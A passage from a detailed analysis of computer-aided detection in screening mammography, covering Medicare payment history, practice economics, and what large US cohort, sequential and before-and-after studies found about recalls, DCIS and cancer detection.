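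*Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*, a 2021 review, explains Medicare's higher payments for CAD as an attempt to ease a shortage of radiologists trained to read mammograms, which it attributes to low fees. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the use of CAD as a second reader, which lengthens each reading. A higher fee for the reading itself would have addressed the shortage more directly.

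Neither the FDA nor CMS asked whether CAD was worth its price. The FDA considers whether a device is safe and effective for its stated purpose, and does not consider cost. CMS sets fees according to the resources a service uses, so the cost of the CAD scanner and software helped to justify the fee. A CMS spokeswoman told the Center for Public Integrity that the agency does not raise or lower payments after a "clinical assessment of efficacy".

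A 2008 law has since given CMS the power to add preventive services based on evidence, and the agency has refused to cover virtual colonoscopy. Fenton and colleagues pointed out that Congress can still add benefits, so a manufacturer with weak evidence has reason to go to Congress first.

### The rise in use

Fenton and colleagues estimated CAD use from cancer-registry records linked to Medicare claims for women aged 68 to 89. CAD use rose from 4.8% of screening mammograms in 2001 to 26.9% in 2003. A later study by the same group, summarised in The ASCO Post's *Effect of Computer-Aided Detection in Mammography Screening on Cost and DCIS Diagnosis*, estimated that use rose from 3.5% in 2001 to 79.7% in 2009. The table shows these estimates alongside the Center for Public Integrity's figures for the share of Medicare mammography claims that were for digital images.

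| Year | Screening mammograms with CAD | Mammography claims for digital images |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 4.8% | No figure |
| 2003 | 26.9% | 4% |
| 2005 | No figure | 10% |
| 2008 | 74% | 53% |
| 2009 | 79.7% | No figure |

CAD also became the norm outside Medicare. BCSC facilities recorded 5.2 million screening mammograms for women of all ages between 2000 and 2012. The share that were digital and read with CAD rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012.

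### What one practice stood to earn

A practice that read 10,000 screening mammograms in 2003 and collected the full Medicare rate of $19.13 for CAD on each would have brought in $191,300 that year, more than the 1998 list price of ImageChecker. It would have recovered that price after about 9,400 mammograms. Fenton told Nafziger that a practice would break even after about 5,000 and that "everything after that would be money in the bank." He presumably had a lower price in mind, since 5,000 payments at the Medicare rate total about $96,000.

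This assumes that someone pays the fee for every woman, but most women who attend screening are too young for Medicare. At one Texas clinic that the Center for Public Integrity visited, Medicare patients made up only about a tenth of the business. The table shows how much the result depends on whether other insurers pay, assuming that those that do match the Medicare rate.

| Share of mammograms that earn the fee | Extra income per year | Time to recover $179,500 |
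|---|---|---|
| 100% | $191,300 | 11 months |
| 50% | $95,650 | 1.9 years |
| 10% | $19,130 | 9.4 years |

For a practice like the Texas clinic, Medicare's fee alone would hardly have justified buying a CAD system. The billing code mattered more because it also gave private insurers a standard way to pay for CAD.

The money also went mostly to whoever owned the equipment. In the first case, the technical part of the fee comes to $158,200 a year and the radiologists' part to $33,100. Reviewing the marks takes 64 hours a year at the 23 seconds per examination that Tchou and colleagues measured, so the radiologists earn about $518 an hour for it. In 2000 Medicare allowed up to $21.69 for interpreting a screening mammogram, or about $662 an hour at 118 seconds each. A radiologist with a full worklist would have earned more by spending the time reading other mammograms.

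Nafziger therefore had reason to doubt that radiologists gained financially from CAD. CAD made reading take longer, and with film, their staff also had to feed every image into the scanner. The financial incentive was much stronger for hospitals that owned the machine, or for radiologists who owned their practice and kept both parts of the fee.

### Payment, digital imaging and lawsuits

The timing suggests that Medicare payment was the main reason for the early growth. Practices could buy ImageChecker for almost three years before Medicare paid separately for its use, but few did. Within two years of the first payments, use had risen more than fivefold.

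But other changes came in the same years as the fee. Freer and Ulissey published their favourable results in September 2001, and rival systems reached the market in 2002. Nafziger notes that greater awareness or better evidence could also have drawn radiologists to CAD, and that the study by Fenton and colleagues shows only a correlation. Comparison with practices that could not collect the fee would have helped to separate these causes, but Medicare introduced the fee nationwide.

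Digital imaging cannot explain the early growth in CAD use. In 2003, only 4% of Medicare mammography claims were for digital images. Even if radiologists had used CAD on all of them, at least 23 of the 27 percentage points of CAD use would have been on film.

Digital mammography probably contributed a good deal to the spread of CAD after 2005, because a practice with a digital machine has no films to scan and can add CAD with little extra effort. Between 2003 and 2008, CAD use rose by 47 percentage points and the digital share of mammograms rose by 49. The new machines don't explain the whole rise, however, because CAD was clearly also spreading among practices that used film. In 2003, at most 28% of film mammograms had CAD, even if radiologists used it on no digital images. In 2008, film made up 47% of all mammograms. Even if every digital mammogram had CAD that year, film mammograms with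 CAD made up 21% of the total, so at least 45% of film mammograms had it. These limits are approximate because the digital figures include diagnostic mammograms.

Digital machines did not always come with CAD. Between 2003 and 2009, radiologists at the BCSC facilities in the largest cohort study read 21% of digital screening mammograms without it.

The effect of lawsuits is harder to judge. A practice might buy CAD for fear that a patient whose cancer was missed would ask in court why it had not used an available aid. But CAD can also produce evidence against a radiologist who dismissed the software's mark on a cancer. The threat of lawsuits is unlikely to have started the rise in CAD use, because radiologists already faced it between 1998 and 2001, when hardly any of them used CAD. It could have helped to sustain the rise, because a practice without CAD looks more vulnerable to a lawsuit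 once most neighbouring practices have it.

CAD remained standard even after the fee fell to $7, when the practice with 10,000 mammograms would collect at most $70,000 a year, little more than a third of the 2003 amount. Something other than the size of the fee must have kept it in use. By then most practices had already bought CAD, and each further examination required little beyond the radiologist's time.

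### After the separate fee

In 2015, Diagnostic Imaging reported that Fenton had called on Congress to withdraw the Medicare benefit for CAD. Congress did not, but the separate fee ended in 2017, when the definitions of the mammography billing codes changed to include CAD "when performed". Since then, a practice has received one payment for a screening mammogram whether or not it uses CAD, so the fee is no longer a reason to add the software.

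The bundled codes also apply to newer deep-learning systems that mark suspicious areas on a mammogram, because these are still computer-aided detection. A practice that uses one for detection cannot bill separately for it under these codes. According to the 2021 review, AI tools in radiology were "highly unlikely" to attract additional payments.

Manufacturers now face almost the reverse of R2's position in 1998. R2 chose the FDA's most demanding route to approval, partly to deter competitors, and then obtained a fee for its customers. In 2020 the FDA moved ImageChecker and similar software into a lower-risk class, which gives new products an easier route to market. But practices that buy them now have to recover the cost by reading mammograms faster, attracting more patients or charging women directly.

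## Recalls, biopsies and cancers in large US cohorts

Medicare began paying for CAD before anyone had measured its effect across many ordinary practices. Four large cohort studies, published between 2007 and 2015, compared routine screening with and without it. None found that radiologists detected more invasive cancers with CAD. All four found more DCIS, though in two of them the difference could be chance. Two studies that relied on film found more recalls with CAD, and a Medicare study found more follow-up tests, but the study of digital mammograms found no increase in recalls.

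Researchers in a cohort study compare existing groups rather than deciding who gets CAD. They use statistical models to adjust for known differences between the groups, such as the women's ages, but unrecorded differences can still distort the results.

### Seven facilities before and after CAD

Joshua Fenton and his colleagues published the earliest of the four studies in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in April 2007. It covered 429,345 screening mammograms of women aged 40 or over at 43 BCSC facilities in Washington State, New Hampshire and Colorado between 1998 and 2002. The seven facilities described earlier adopted CAD in that period, and all chose ImageChecker. Six then used it on every screening mammogram, and the other used it on about 80%. The table shows their results before and after they adopted CAD, next to those of the 36 facilities that never did.

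| Measure | 36 facilities without CAD | Seven facilities before CAD | The same seven with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening mammograms | 313,259 | 84,900 | 31,186 |
| Recall rate | 11.2% | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Specificity | 89.2% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Sensitivity | 83.7% | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| PPV | 4.2% | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 | 14.3 | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 4.70 | 4.15 | 4.20 |
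| Invasive cancers detected per 1,000 | 3.71 | 2.98 | 2.63 |
| DCIS detected per 1,000 | 0.98 | 1.17 | 1.57 |

With CAD, the seven facilities recalled 31 more women per 1,000, and there were about three more biopsies per 1,000, but the cancer detection rate hardly changed. The increases in recalls and biopsies were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce changes so large.

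The recall rate at the seven facilities that adopted CAD started below that of the other 36 and ended well above it. Fenton's team considered whether the unusually low initial rate might have drifted back towards the average even without CAD, but that would not explain a rise well past the other facilities. The seven facilities' patients and radiologists changed little in the meantime. The women's mean age, for instance, went from 55.1 to 55.4.

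Sensitivity rose by 3.6 percentage points with CAD, but the detection rate rose by only 0.05 per 1,000 mammograms because there were slightly fewer cancers to find, 5.00 per 1,000 compared with 5.16 before. Had the cancer rate stayed at 5.16, a sensitivity of 84.0% would have raised the detection rate by 0.18, to 4.33 per 1,000. Neither the increase in sensitivity nor the increase in the detection rate was statistically significant.

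The 12% fall in invasive cancers detected similarly reflects fewer women having the disease, about 3.3 per 1,000 in the CAD period, down from 3.8. Radiologists found roughly 80% of invasive cancers with CAD and 78% before it, so the fall is not evidence that CAD made them overlook invasive disease.

The study's main weakness is that only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate with CAD runs from 3.51 to 4.98 per 1,000. A 19.5% increase in detection, the gain that Freer and Ulissey reported, would have given a rate of 4.96, which is inside the interval. Fenton's team estimated that reliably measuring CAD's effect on sensitivity would take about 750,000 mammograms, half of them with CAD. The 2007 data strongly support an increase in recalls with CAD, but they are weak evidence that it finds no more cancers.

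The team adjusted for differences between women, radiologists and facilities with a regression model that expresses the effect of CAD as an odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 1 means no difference. For specificity the odds ratio was 0.68, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 0.72. A specificity of 90.2% corresponds to odds of 9.2, and multiplying by 0.68 gives 6.3, or a specificity of about 86.2%. The adjusted fall is therefore a little larger than the raw one. For sensitivity the odds ratio was 1.46, but its confidence interval ran from 0.81 to 2.63, so the result is compatible with a loss as well as a large gain.

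### Did CAD reduce accuracy?

The study concluded that CAD made mammography less accurate overall, based on the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. This curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the decision threshold changes. The area is 1 for a perfect reader and 0.5 for one who guesses. The modeled area was 0.919 without CAD and 0.871 with it.

Robert Nishikawa, a CAD researcher at the University of Chicago, where R2's technology originated, thought the curve looked incorrect. He told Diagnostic Imaging, in *Radiologists pan study critical of computer-aided detection* (2007), that the most controversial step was pooling the seven CAD facilities with the 36 others, whose patients were very different. He also said the radiologists in the CAD group were more experienced and more likely to practise double reading. But in the study's own figures, radiologists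 with less than ten years' experience read 27% of the mammograms with CAD, compared with 17% at facilities that never adopted it, and double reading was less common at the CAD facilities.

Nishikawa's doubt about the curve still has some force. In the simplest ROC model, suspicion follows one bell curve among women with cancer and another, of equal width, among women without it. The distance between the two curves measures how well readers tell the groups apart:

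*d′* = *z*(sensitivity) + *z*(specificity)

Here *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. For the seven facilities, *d′* was 0.86 + 1.29 = 2.15 before CAD and 0.99 + 1.14 = 2.13 with it, which correspond to nearly equal areas of 0.936 and 0.934. On this rough calculation, the radiologists could tell cancers from healthy tissue as well as before but had lowered their decision threshold. The calculation ignores the study's adjustments and the uncertainty in sensitivity, so it does not refute the published areas, but it does make the loss of accuracy the least certain of the study's findings. The rise in recalls is much more certain because it appears within the seven facilities, without any pooling.

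Other critics said that the radiologists were still learning to use CAD. In *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* (Ridley, 2007), Stamatia Destounis, a radiologist at the Elizabeth Wende Breast Clinic in Rochester, New York, made this point and noted that the radiologists at the CAD facilities were less experienced. Fenton replied that the facilities had used CAD for an average of 18 months and that a learning curve of that length would itself matter. When his team excluded each facility's first three months with CAD, the odds ratio for specificity moved further from 1, from 0.68 to 0.62. The loss of specificity should have shrunk if radiologists had been learning to dismiss false marks.

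Andy Smith of Hologic, which by then owned R2, told Ridley that virtually none of the study's conclusions were statistically significant. The change in the number of cancers detected was not significant, but the changes in recalls, biopsies and PPV were. Smith also pointed to a trend towards fewer interval cancers. The rate did fall, from about 1.0 to 0.8 per 1,000, but only about 25 women in the CAD period had such a cancer.

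People on both sides had commercial ties. Carl D'Orsi of Emory University, one of Fenton's co-authors, was a paid adviser to R2 and owned shares in it. He attributed the fall in accuracy to the large number of false marks and expected the software to improve.

Daniel Kopans of Harvard Medical School objected that the study had not tested whether CAD helps radiologists find cancers at an earlier stage. Tommy Cupples, a CAD researcher in private practice, told Ridley that nobody could judge the clinical benefit without knowing the size and stage of the cancers. Fenton agreed that this needed further study.

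### Ninety facilities and the stage of cancer

Four years later, Fenton, Abraham and colleagues addressed this objection in a larger study, *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (2011), which examined more than 1.6 million film mammograms of 684,956 women. According to MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* (2011), the mammograms came from 90 BCSC facilities in seven states between 1998 and 2006. Twenty-five facilities adopted CAD and used it for an average of about 28 months. NEJM Clinician reports that 1,013 women with cancer had been screened with CAD, more than six times as many as in the 2007 study.

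Recalls also rose in this study, but by much less. At the facilities that adopted CAD, the recall rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, or five more recalls per 1,000 women, compared with 31 in the earlier study. Specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4%. The adjusted odds ratio for specificity was 0.87, which would lower a specificity of 91.9% to about 90.8%, so the true effect may be nearer to one percentage point than to half a point.

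The raw number of cancers detected fell after facilities adopted CAD. *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (Yee, 2011) gives the figures before and after adoption.

| Measure | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Invasive cancers detected per 1,000 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| DCIS detected per 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Invasive cancers at stage 1 | 60% | 58% |
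| Invasive cancers at stage 3 | 6% | 9% |
| Mean size of invasive tumours | 18.6 mm | 19.4 mm |
| Invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes | 73% | 74% |

The fall in detection should not be attributed to CAD. The model accounted for the women's characteristics, their use of hormone therapy and the year of the mammogram, an adjustment missing from the main model in 2007. The adjusted odds ratio for detecting any cancer was 1.01, or practically no difference. The odds ratio for sensitivity was 0.96 for invasive cancer and 1.55 for DCIS, though the DCIS result was not statistically significant.

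If CAD had led radiologists to find cancers earlier, more of the invasive cancers should have been small and at stage 1. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.97 for stage 1 and 0.92 for tumours of 15 mm or less, and neither differed significantly from 1. These results bear more directly on what Kopans and Cupples argued than detection rates do.

The larger study probably includes many of the same mammograms as the 2007 study, so their results are not fully independent. Both used BCSC facilities, and the three states and five years of the 2007 study fall within the range of the larger one. The researchers had no record of whether the radiologist used CAD on a particular mammogram, so they assumed that facilities used it on every examination after adopting it. Any mammograms that radiologists read without CAD in that period would make its effects look smaller than they were.

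Critics now focused on the age of the data. Yee reported in *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study* that Michael Linver, a radiologist in New Mexico, argued that CAD had improved greatly since 2006. Bonnie Rush, president of Breast Imaging Specialists, added that film-based CAD may have worked less well than the digital systems that replaced it. Fenton and colleagues had acknowledged that scanning a film can introduce noise and impair the software's performance, but they also cited small retrospective studies in which CAD had similar effects on film and digital images.

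Others were not surprised by the result. Wendie Berg of the University of Pittsburgh told Yee that a 2004 study by her colleague David Gur had already found no significant change in recalls or cancer detection with CAD.

### Women on Medicare

Fenton's next study used different records and produced the result most favourable to CAD. *Short-Term Outcomes of Screening Mammography Using Computer-Aided Detection* (2013) covered 409,459 mammograms performed between 2001 and 2006 on 163,099 women aged 67 to 89. As in their estimates of CAD use, the researchers linked cancer-registry records to Medicare claims, which showed whether each mammogram had included CAD. The two earlier studies had data only on when each facility adopted the software.

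The study found no difference in the incidence of invasive cancer, but women screened with CAD were more likely to be diagnosed with DCIS. Health Imaging reported that their invasive cancers were also at an earlier stage. If the total number of invasive cancers is the same and more are at an early stage, fewer must be advanced. Fewer advanced cancers is the purpose of early detection, and this result is the best evidence for CAD in any of the four studies.

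The finding conflicts with the 2011 study, which covered nearly the same years and found no improvement in stage. The Medicare women were older, which might account for some of the difference. Practices that bought CAD early may also have been better in other ways, such as at arranging follow-up. The Medicare study measured only short-term outcomes, and an earlier stage at diagnosis does not prove that fewer women died.

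Women without breast cancer had more tests after screening with CAD. In *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study*, Yee reports odds ratios of 1.28 for a diagnostic mammogram, 1.07 for an ultrasound and 1.10 for a biopsy. Medicare claims show which tests a woman had but not how the radiologist classified her screening mammogram, so these figures measure false positives only indirectly, and sensitivity and specificity could not be calculated.

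Few Medicare claims in those years were for digital images, so most of these mammograms must have been on film. The study therefore could not refute the objection that digital CAD works better.

### Digital mammograms

Constance Lehman of the University of Washington and her colleagues studied CAD only on digital mammograms. Their 2015 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* compared 495,818 screening mammograms that radiologists read with CAD and 129,807 that they read without it, all from 66 BCSC facilities between 2003 and 2009. The researchers compared readings from the same period rather than each facility's results before and after it adopted CAD.

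| Measure | Without CAD | With CAD | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | 9.1% | 8.7% | 0.96 (0.89–1.04) |
| Specificity | 91.4% | 91.6% | 1.02 (0.94–1.11) |
| Sensitivity | 87.3% | 85.3% | 0.81 (0.60–1.10) |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 4.10 | 4.06 | 0.99 (0.84–1.15) |
| Invasive cancers detected per 1,000 | 3.05 | 2.91 | 0.92 (0.77–1.08) |
| DCIS detected per 1,000 | 0.95 | 1.19 | 1.39 (1.03–1.87) |
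| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 1.14 (0.87–1.50) |

Only the difference in DCIS was statistically significant, at roughly one more case per 4,200 women. The trend towards fewer interval cancers that Smith had seen in the 2007 data did not reappear, and the interval cancer rate was slightly higher with CAD.

With 2,520 cancers in the CAD group, this study could rule out effects that the 2007 study could not. Its interval for cancer detection has an upper limit of about a 15% gain. Lehman's team attributed the most optimistic view of CAD, a 20% gain in sensitivity, to Freer and Ulissey and to articles by Stephen Feig, Robyn Birdwell and others. In 2009 Birdwell had argued that the preponderance of evidence supported CAD. Lehman's data do not fit a lasting 20% increase in cancers detected, although a flat detection rate can hide some benefit if CAD leads to earlier diagnoses.

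The recall rates of 8.7% with CAD and 9.1% without it are the model's estimates for a typical radiologist. The raw recall rate was higher with CAD, at 10.3% (51,087 of 495,818 women), than without it, at 9.0% (11,701 of 129,807). Some radiologists recall far more women than others. If those radiologists read a large share of the CAD mammograms, the raw rate with CAD will be higher even if the software has no effect.

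Comparing the same radiologists' readings with and without CAD avoids this problem. Of the 271 radiologists in the study, 107 read some mammograms with CAD and others without it. Their specificity was 90.7% with CAD and 89.6% without, a difference that was not significant after adjustment (odds ratio 1.02). This supports the model's estimate that CAD did not raise recalls.

In the same comparison, sensitivity was lower with CAD (83.3%) than without it (89.6%), with an odds ratio of 0.53 (confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Lehman's team suggested that radiologists may overlook cancers that the software doesn't mark, but urged caution because the result came from a subgroup analysis.

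That warning is justified, partly because these radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. If cancer was as common among those women as in the whole group without CAD, about 226 of them had it, and the 6.3-point gap amounts to around 14 cancers. The radiologists may also have used CAD more often for difficult mammograms, which would lower their sensitivity with it. The upper end of the interval is close to 1, so a few different readings could have made the result statistically insignificant.

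The two groups of women also differed considerably. Non-Hispanic white women made up 83% of those screened with CAD but only 49% of those screened without it, and breast density was missing for 40% of the mammograms without CAD. The model adjusted for race and ethnicity, age, time since the last mammogram, year and registry. 2 Minute Medicine notes that such imbalances may accompany other differences that the researchers did not measure.

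### What the four studies agree on

The table compares the main results. Where it gives two numbers, the first is without CAD and the second with it.

| | 2007 | 2011 | 2013 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 429,345 | More than 1.6 million | 409,459 | 625,625 |
| Years | 1998–2002 | 1998–2006 | 2001–2006 | 2003–2009 |
| Images | Mostly film | Film | Mostly film | Digital |
| How researchers identified CAD use | Date the facility adopted it | Date the facility adopted it | Medicare claim | Record of the examination |
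| Recall rate | 10.1%, 13.2% | 8.4%, 8.9% | More follow-up tests | 9.1%, 8.7% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 4.15, 4.20 | 3.6, 3.2 | Not a measure in the study | 4.10, 4.06 |
| Invasive cancers per 1,000 | 2.98, 2.63 | 2.8, 2.3 | No difference | 3.05, 2.91 |
| DCIS per 1,000 | 1.17, 1.57 | 0.8, 0.9 | More with CAD | 0.95, 1.19 |

The most consistent result is that CAD did not increase the number of invasive cancers found. This result holds for film and digital images, for women of different ages, and for three ways of identifying who had CAD. Chance is unlikely to explain a result that recurs in studies this large, but the studies could all share a bias if practices that used CAD differed from others in unmeasured ways.

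At a 2011 conference, Nishikawa argued that most studies of CAD were invalid because they judged it by the number of cancers detected, when users can at best hope to find cancers at an earlier stage. AuntMinnie's *CARS* (2011) reported that he considered earlier detection a worthwhile benefit. His argument weakens the evidence from flat detection rates but does not apply to the data on stage and tumour size, on which the 2011 and 2013 studies disagree.

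When critics cited more favourable trials, Fenton replied that radiologists follow the instructions more closely in a trial than in a busy practice. His data came from community practice, which he told Diagnostic Imaging is what ultimately affects the population. On this view, CAD might work well when experts use it but still do little for most women.

### The extra DCIS

The increase in DCIS is plausible because the software marks calcifications more reliably than masses, and DCIS often appears as calcifications. Researchers disagree over whether finding more DCIS helps women.

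Feig, a radiologist at the University of California, Irvine, regarded the 2007 figures as a success for CAD. He told Ridley that most DCIS detected by mammography is real cancer and will progress to invasive disease in most cases. He said the rise in DCIS from 28.1% to 37.4% of cancers detected was evidence of a shift to earlier diagnosis.

That comparison exaggerates the shift, because the share of DCIS also rises when radiologists find fewer invasive cancers. If the seven facilities had kept detecting 2.98 invasive cancers per 1,000, the extra DCIS would have raised the DCIS share to 34.5%. About a third of the apparent shift comes from the fall in invasive cancers, which occurred mostly because fewer women had them.

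Fenton answered that many cases of DCIS may grow so slowly that they would never come to light in a woman's lifetime, and that others might be found without CAD at a later routine mammogram, as early invasive cancer. Overdiagnosis is the diagnosis of a disease that would never have caused harm. Doctors usually treat DCIS once they find it, so a woman who is overdiagnosed is likely to be treated without benefit. The risk of overdiagnosis is greatest among older women, who have fewer years in which a slow-growing lesion could become dangerous. According to The ASCO Post, Fenton and his colleagues said in the 2013 study that many of the DCIS lesions found in Medicare patients may be overdiagnosed.

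D'Orsi defended the detection of DCIS even though he had co-authored the critical 2007 study. He told Diagnostic Imaging that radiologists cannot tell from the images which cases could kill and which will stay dormant. That uncertainty is a stronger reason to investigate DCIS that a radiologist has already seen than to buy software that finds more of it, because the extra cases may not have needed finding.

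Extra DCIS can also raise sensitivity without helping radiologists find a cancer they would otherwise have missed, because DCIS that would not have surfaced within a year counts as a detected cancer when found but not as a missed cancer when overlooked. Before CAD, radiologists at the seven facilities found 4.15 of 5.16 cancers per 1,000. If CAD added 0.40 such cases per 1,000, radiologists would find 4.55 of 5.56, and sensitivity would rise from 80.4% to 81.8%.

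Researchers would need to follow women for many years to settle the dispute. If the extra DCIS would have become invasive, treating it should eventually reduce the number of invasive cancers among women screened with CAD. The three BCSC studies included only cancers diagnosed within a year of each mammogram, which is too soon for this effect to appear.

### Why recalls rose only in some studies

The increase in recalls was large in the 2007 study, small in the 2011 study and absent in the 2015 study. The switch from film to digital images, which removed the noise that scanning adds, may partly explain the difference. It can't fully explain it, because the 2007 and 2011 studies both relied on film and their results still differed by a factor of six.

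Better software could explain why CAD's effect on recalls gradually weakened. The seven facilities in the 2007 study used versions of ImageChecker from before 2003. Later versions may have placed fewer false marks, and Rush told Yee that they did. However, the improved software did not help radiologists find more invasive cancers.

Experience is a less convincing explanation. The 2007 study found that the effect on specificity did not fade over an average of 18 months, and Lehman's team saw no difference when they excluded each radiologist's first year with CAD. Longer experience could still matter if it takes radiologists several years to learn to ignore false marks.

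The 2007 result may also partly reflect changes at individual facilities. There were only seven, so a change of policy or staff at one or two could have noticeably raised the overall recall rate. The 2011 study had 25 facilities with CAD and adjusted for the year, so its estimate of between five and eleven extra false positives per 1,000 women is a better guide to CAD on film. For digital mammograms, the best estimate is no increase. Neither of these studies separated its results by software version, so it is unclear whether the improvement came from the digital images or from better software.

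## What sequential, before-and-after and randomised studies found

Freer and Ulissey reported that CAD increased the number of cancers detected by almost a fifth, but the four US cohort studies found hardly any increase. The results differ partly because the researchers set up their comparisons differently. In a sequential study, a radiologist records her reading of a mammogram, views the CAD marks and then records a final decision on the same images. In a before-and-after study, researchers compare a practice's results from the years before and after it bought CAD. Other studies, most notably a British randomised trial, have compared a single reader using CAD with two radiologists.

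### Two decisions on the same mammogram

In a sequential study, the same radiologist reads each woman's images before and after seeing the computer's marks, so researchers can count every recall and cancer that resulted from the second reading. Freer and Ulissey did this for a year with 12,860 women at a community breast centre in Plano, Texas. After viewing the marks, they recalled 7.7% of the women instead of 6.5%, or about 150 more, and detected 19.5% more cancers. The share of biopsies that found cancer stayed at 38%.

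At the usual US rate of about four cancers detected per 1,000, a group of this size would yield around 50, so the 19.5% probably represents fewer than a dozen women. The women were also not typical of a long-established screening programme. AuntMinnie's *Microcalcifications can’t escape CAD-enhanced mammography* reported that 27% of them had come for a baseline mammogram, usually a woman's first. Cancers can build up for years before a first mammogram, so there may have been more for CAD to find.

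Morton, Whaley and colleagues (2006), in *Screening mammograms*, applied the same method to 21,349 mammograms and found a smaller gain.

| | First reading | Added after viewing the marks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 2,101 | 199 | 2,300 |
| Biopsies | 256 | 21 | 277 |
| Cancers detected | 105 | 8 | 113 |

The eight additional cancers increased detection by 7.6%, or 0.37 per 1,000 mammograms, while the recall rate rose from 9.84% to 10.77%. CAD led to roughly 24 false positives for each additional cancer, compared with 19 for each cancer found on the first reading. On these figures, recalls prompted by CAD were nearly as likely to find cancer as the radiologists' own.

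But eight is a small number. Its 95% Poisson interval runs from about 3.5 to 16, which corresponds to a gain of between 3% and 15%.

The software marked 86 of the 113 cancers. Assuming that these include the eight it helped to find, it failed to mark 27 of the 105 that the radiologists had already detected. If radiologists had dropped their own recalls whenever CAD left a spot unmarked, they would have missed those 27 cancers while finding only eight more with its help, which is a good argument for the rule against doing so.

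Because of the same rule, the second look can't lower the number of cancers detected. Even a worthless aid would appear neutral or slightly helpful, so only the size of the gain is informative.

In Morton and colleagues' study, about 19,200 of the mammograms did not initially lead to a recall. If about one in 1,000 of these women had an undetected cancer, recalling 199 of them at random would have found about 0.2 cancers. The radiologists' 199 extra recalls found eight, so they clearly weren't choosing women at random. But a second look might have found some of these cancers even without the marks, and a sequential study can't separate the two effects.

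### The first reading may change too

Sequential studies use the radiologist's first reading to estimate what she would have done without CAD. This estimate is poor if she reads differently because she knows she will see the CAD marks afterwards.

Robert Nishikawa, the CAD researcher who criticised the 2007 cohort study, described this problem in his 2011 conference talk. He suggested that busy radiologists might skim the images first, look at the CAD result and only then read properly (AuntMinnie, *Flawed methodology invalidates many breast CAD studies*, 2011).

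Suppose a radiologist who works without CAD finds 80 of every 100 cancers. When she knows CAD will follow, she reads less carefully and finds 76 on her own, then four more from the CAD marks. A sequential study would record those four as a gain of 5%, although she finds just as many cancers without CAD.

Nishikawa also described the opposite bias. Radiologists who plan to publish their results may read more carefully than usual because they don't want colleagues to see how many cancers they missed, and this leaves fewer missed cancers for CAD to find. He said it is unclear from the literature whether either bias, or both, affected the published results. A modest change in the first reading could create or hide a gain of 5% to 10%.

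The stage results from Plano raise a different difficulty, because almost all the additional cancers were early. Early-stage disease (stages 0 and I) rose from 73% to 78% of the cancers Freer and Ulissey detected. For every 100 cancers found on the first reading, 73 were early and 27 were later-stage. After the readers saw the computer's marks, the total was 119.5, of which about 93 were early and 26 later-stage. Allowing for rounding, the number of later-stage cancers did not change.

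Finding more early cancers is encouraging, but screening saves lives only if it leads to fewer advanced cancers in later years. A single round of sequential readings ends too soon to show whether it does.

Levman (2013), in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, is more confident in the design. He lists about a dozen studies that matched each reading with CAD to one without it, including a 2005 study by Robyn Birdwell and colleagues at a university hospital. He considers the studies' comparisons of sensitivity sound. Matching removes differences between groups of women, but it doesn't make the first reading the same as ordinary reading without CAD.

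### The years before and after

A before-and-after study avoids this problem because radiologists in the earlier period did not expect to see any marks. Its result also includes any harm from careless first readings, since the measured detection rate can fall as well as rise. The drawback is that it compares different women in different years.

In David Gur's 2004 study, 24 radiologists at an academic practice read 56,432 mammograms without CAD and 59,139 with it. They detected 3.49 cancers per 1,000 without CAD and 3.55 with it, a gain of 1.7%. The recall rate barely changed, from 11.39% to 11.40%. Among the seven radiologists who read the most mammograms, detection fell by 3.2% and the recall rate fell from 11.62% to 11.05%, but neither change was statistically significant.

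Gur's study is about nine times the size of Freer and Ulissey's, but its 95% confidence interval for the change in detection still runs from an 11% loss to a 19% gain. Morton's 7.6% gain is well within that range. Gur's result is evidence against a gain of 20% or more, but it provides little evidence for or against a smaller one.

In 2005, Cupples, Cunningham and Reynolds reported a far larger gain from a regional screening programme in South Carolina. According to AuntMinnie's *CAD boosts outcomes in regional screening program*, the programme performed 7,872 mammograms without CAD in 1998 and 19,402 with it over the next two years. Diagnostic Imaging reported that cancer detection rose by 16.1%, and detection of invasive cancers of 1 cm or less rose by 164%. The average age at diagnosis fell by 5.3 years.

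Diagnostic Imaging wrote that the study "validates" CAD's effect on early detection, but Cupples and his colleagues called their results positive but generally not statistically significant. At four cancers per 1,000, the 1998 mammograms would have yielded only about 31 cancers, few of them small and invasive, so a 164% rise in their number could reflect only a handful of women.

The fall in age suggests that something besides CAD had changed. Finding a cancer one or two screening rounds sooner lowers a woman's age at diagnosis by a year or two, or perhaps a little more. The additional cancers made up only about 14% of the total, so they could have lowered the average by 5.3 years on their own only if the women who had them were about 38 years younger than the other patients. A change in who came for screening, or chance, is a better explanation, and either could also have affected the detection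 rate.

### Finding a cancer a year earlier

Before-and-after studies have a less obvious weakness, which Nishikawa illustrated with a hypothetical population in which every woman has an annual mammogram and 100 new cancers become detectable each year. Radiologists find 80 of the new cancers and miss 20 without CAD, but find 90 and miss 10 with it. They always find a missed cancer the following year.

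| Year | New cancers | Left over from the year before | Cancers found | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each year before CAD | 100 | 20 | 80 + 20 = 100 | 20 |
| First year with CAD | 100 | 20 | 90 + 20 = 110 | 10 |
| Second year with CAD | 100 | 10 | 90 + 10 = 100 | 10 |
| Each later year | 100 | 10 | 90 + 10 = 100 | 10 |

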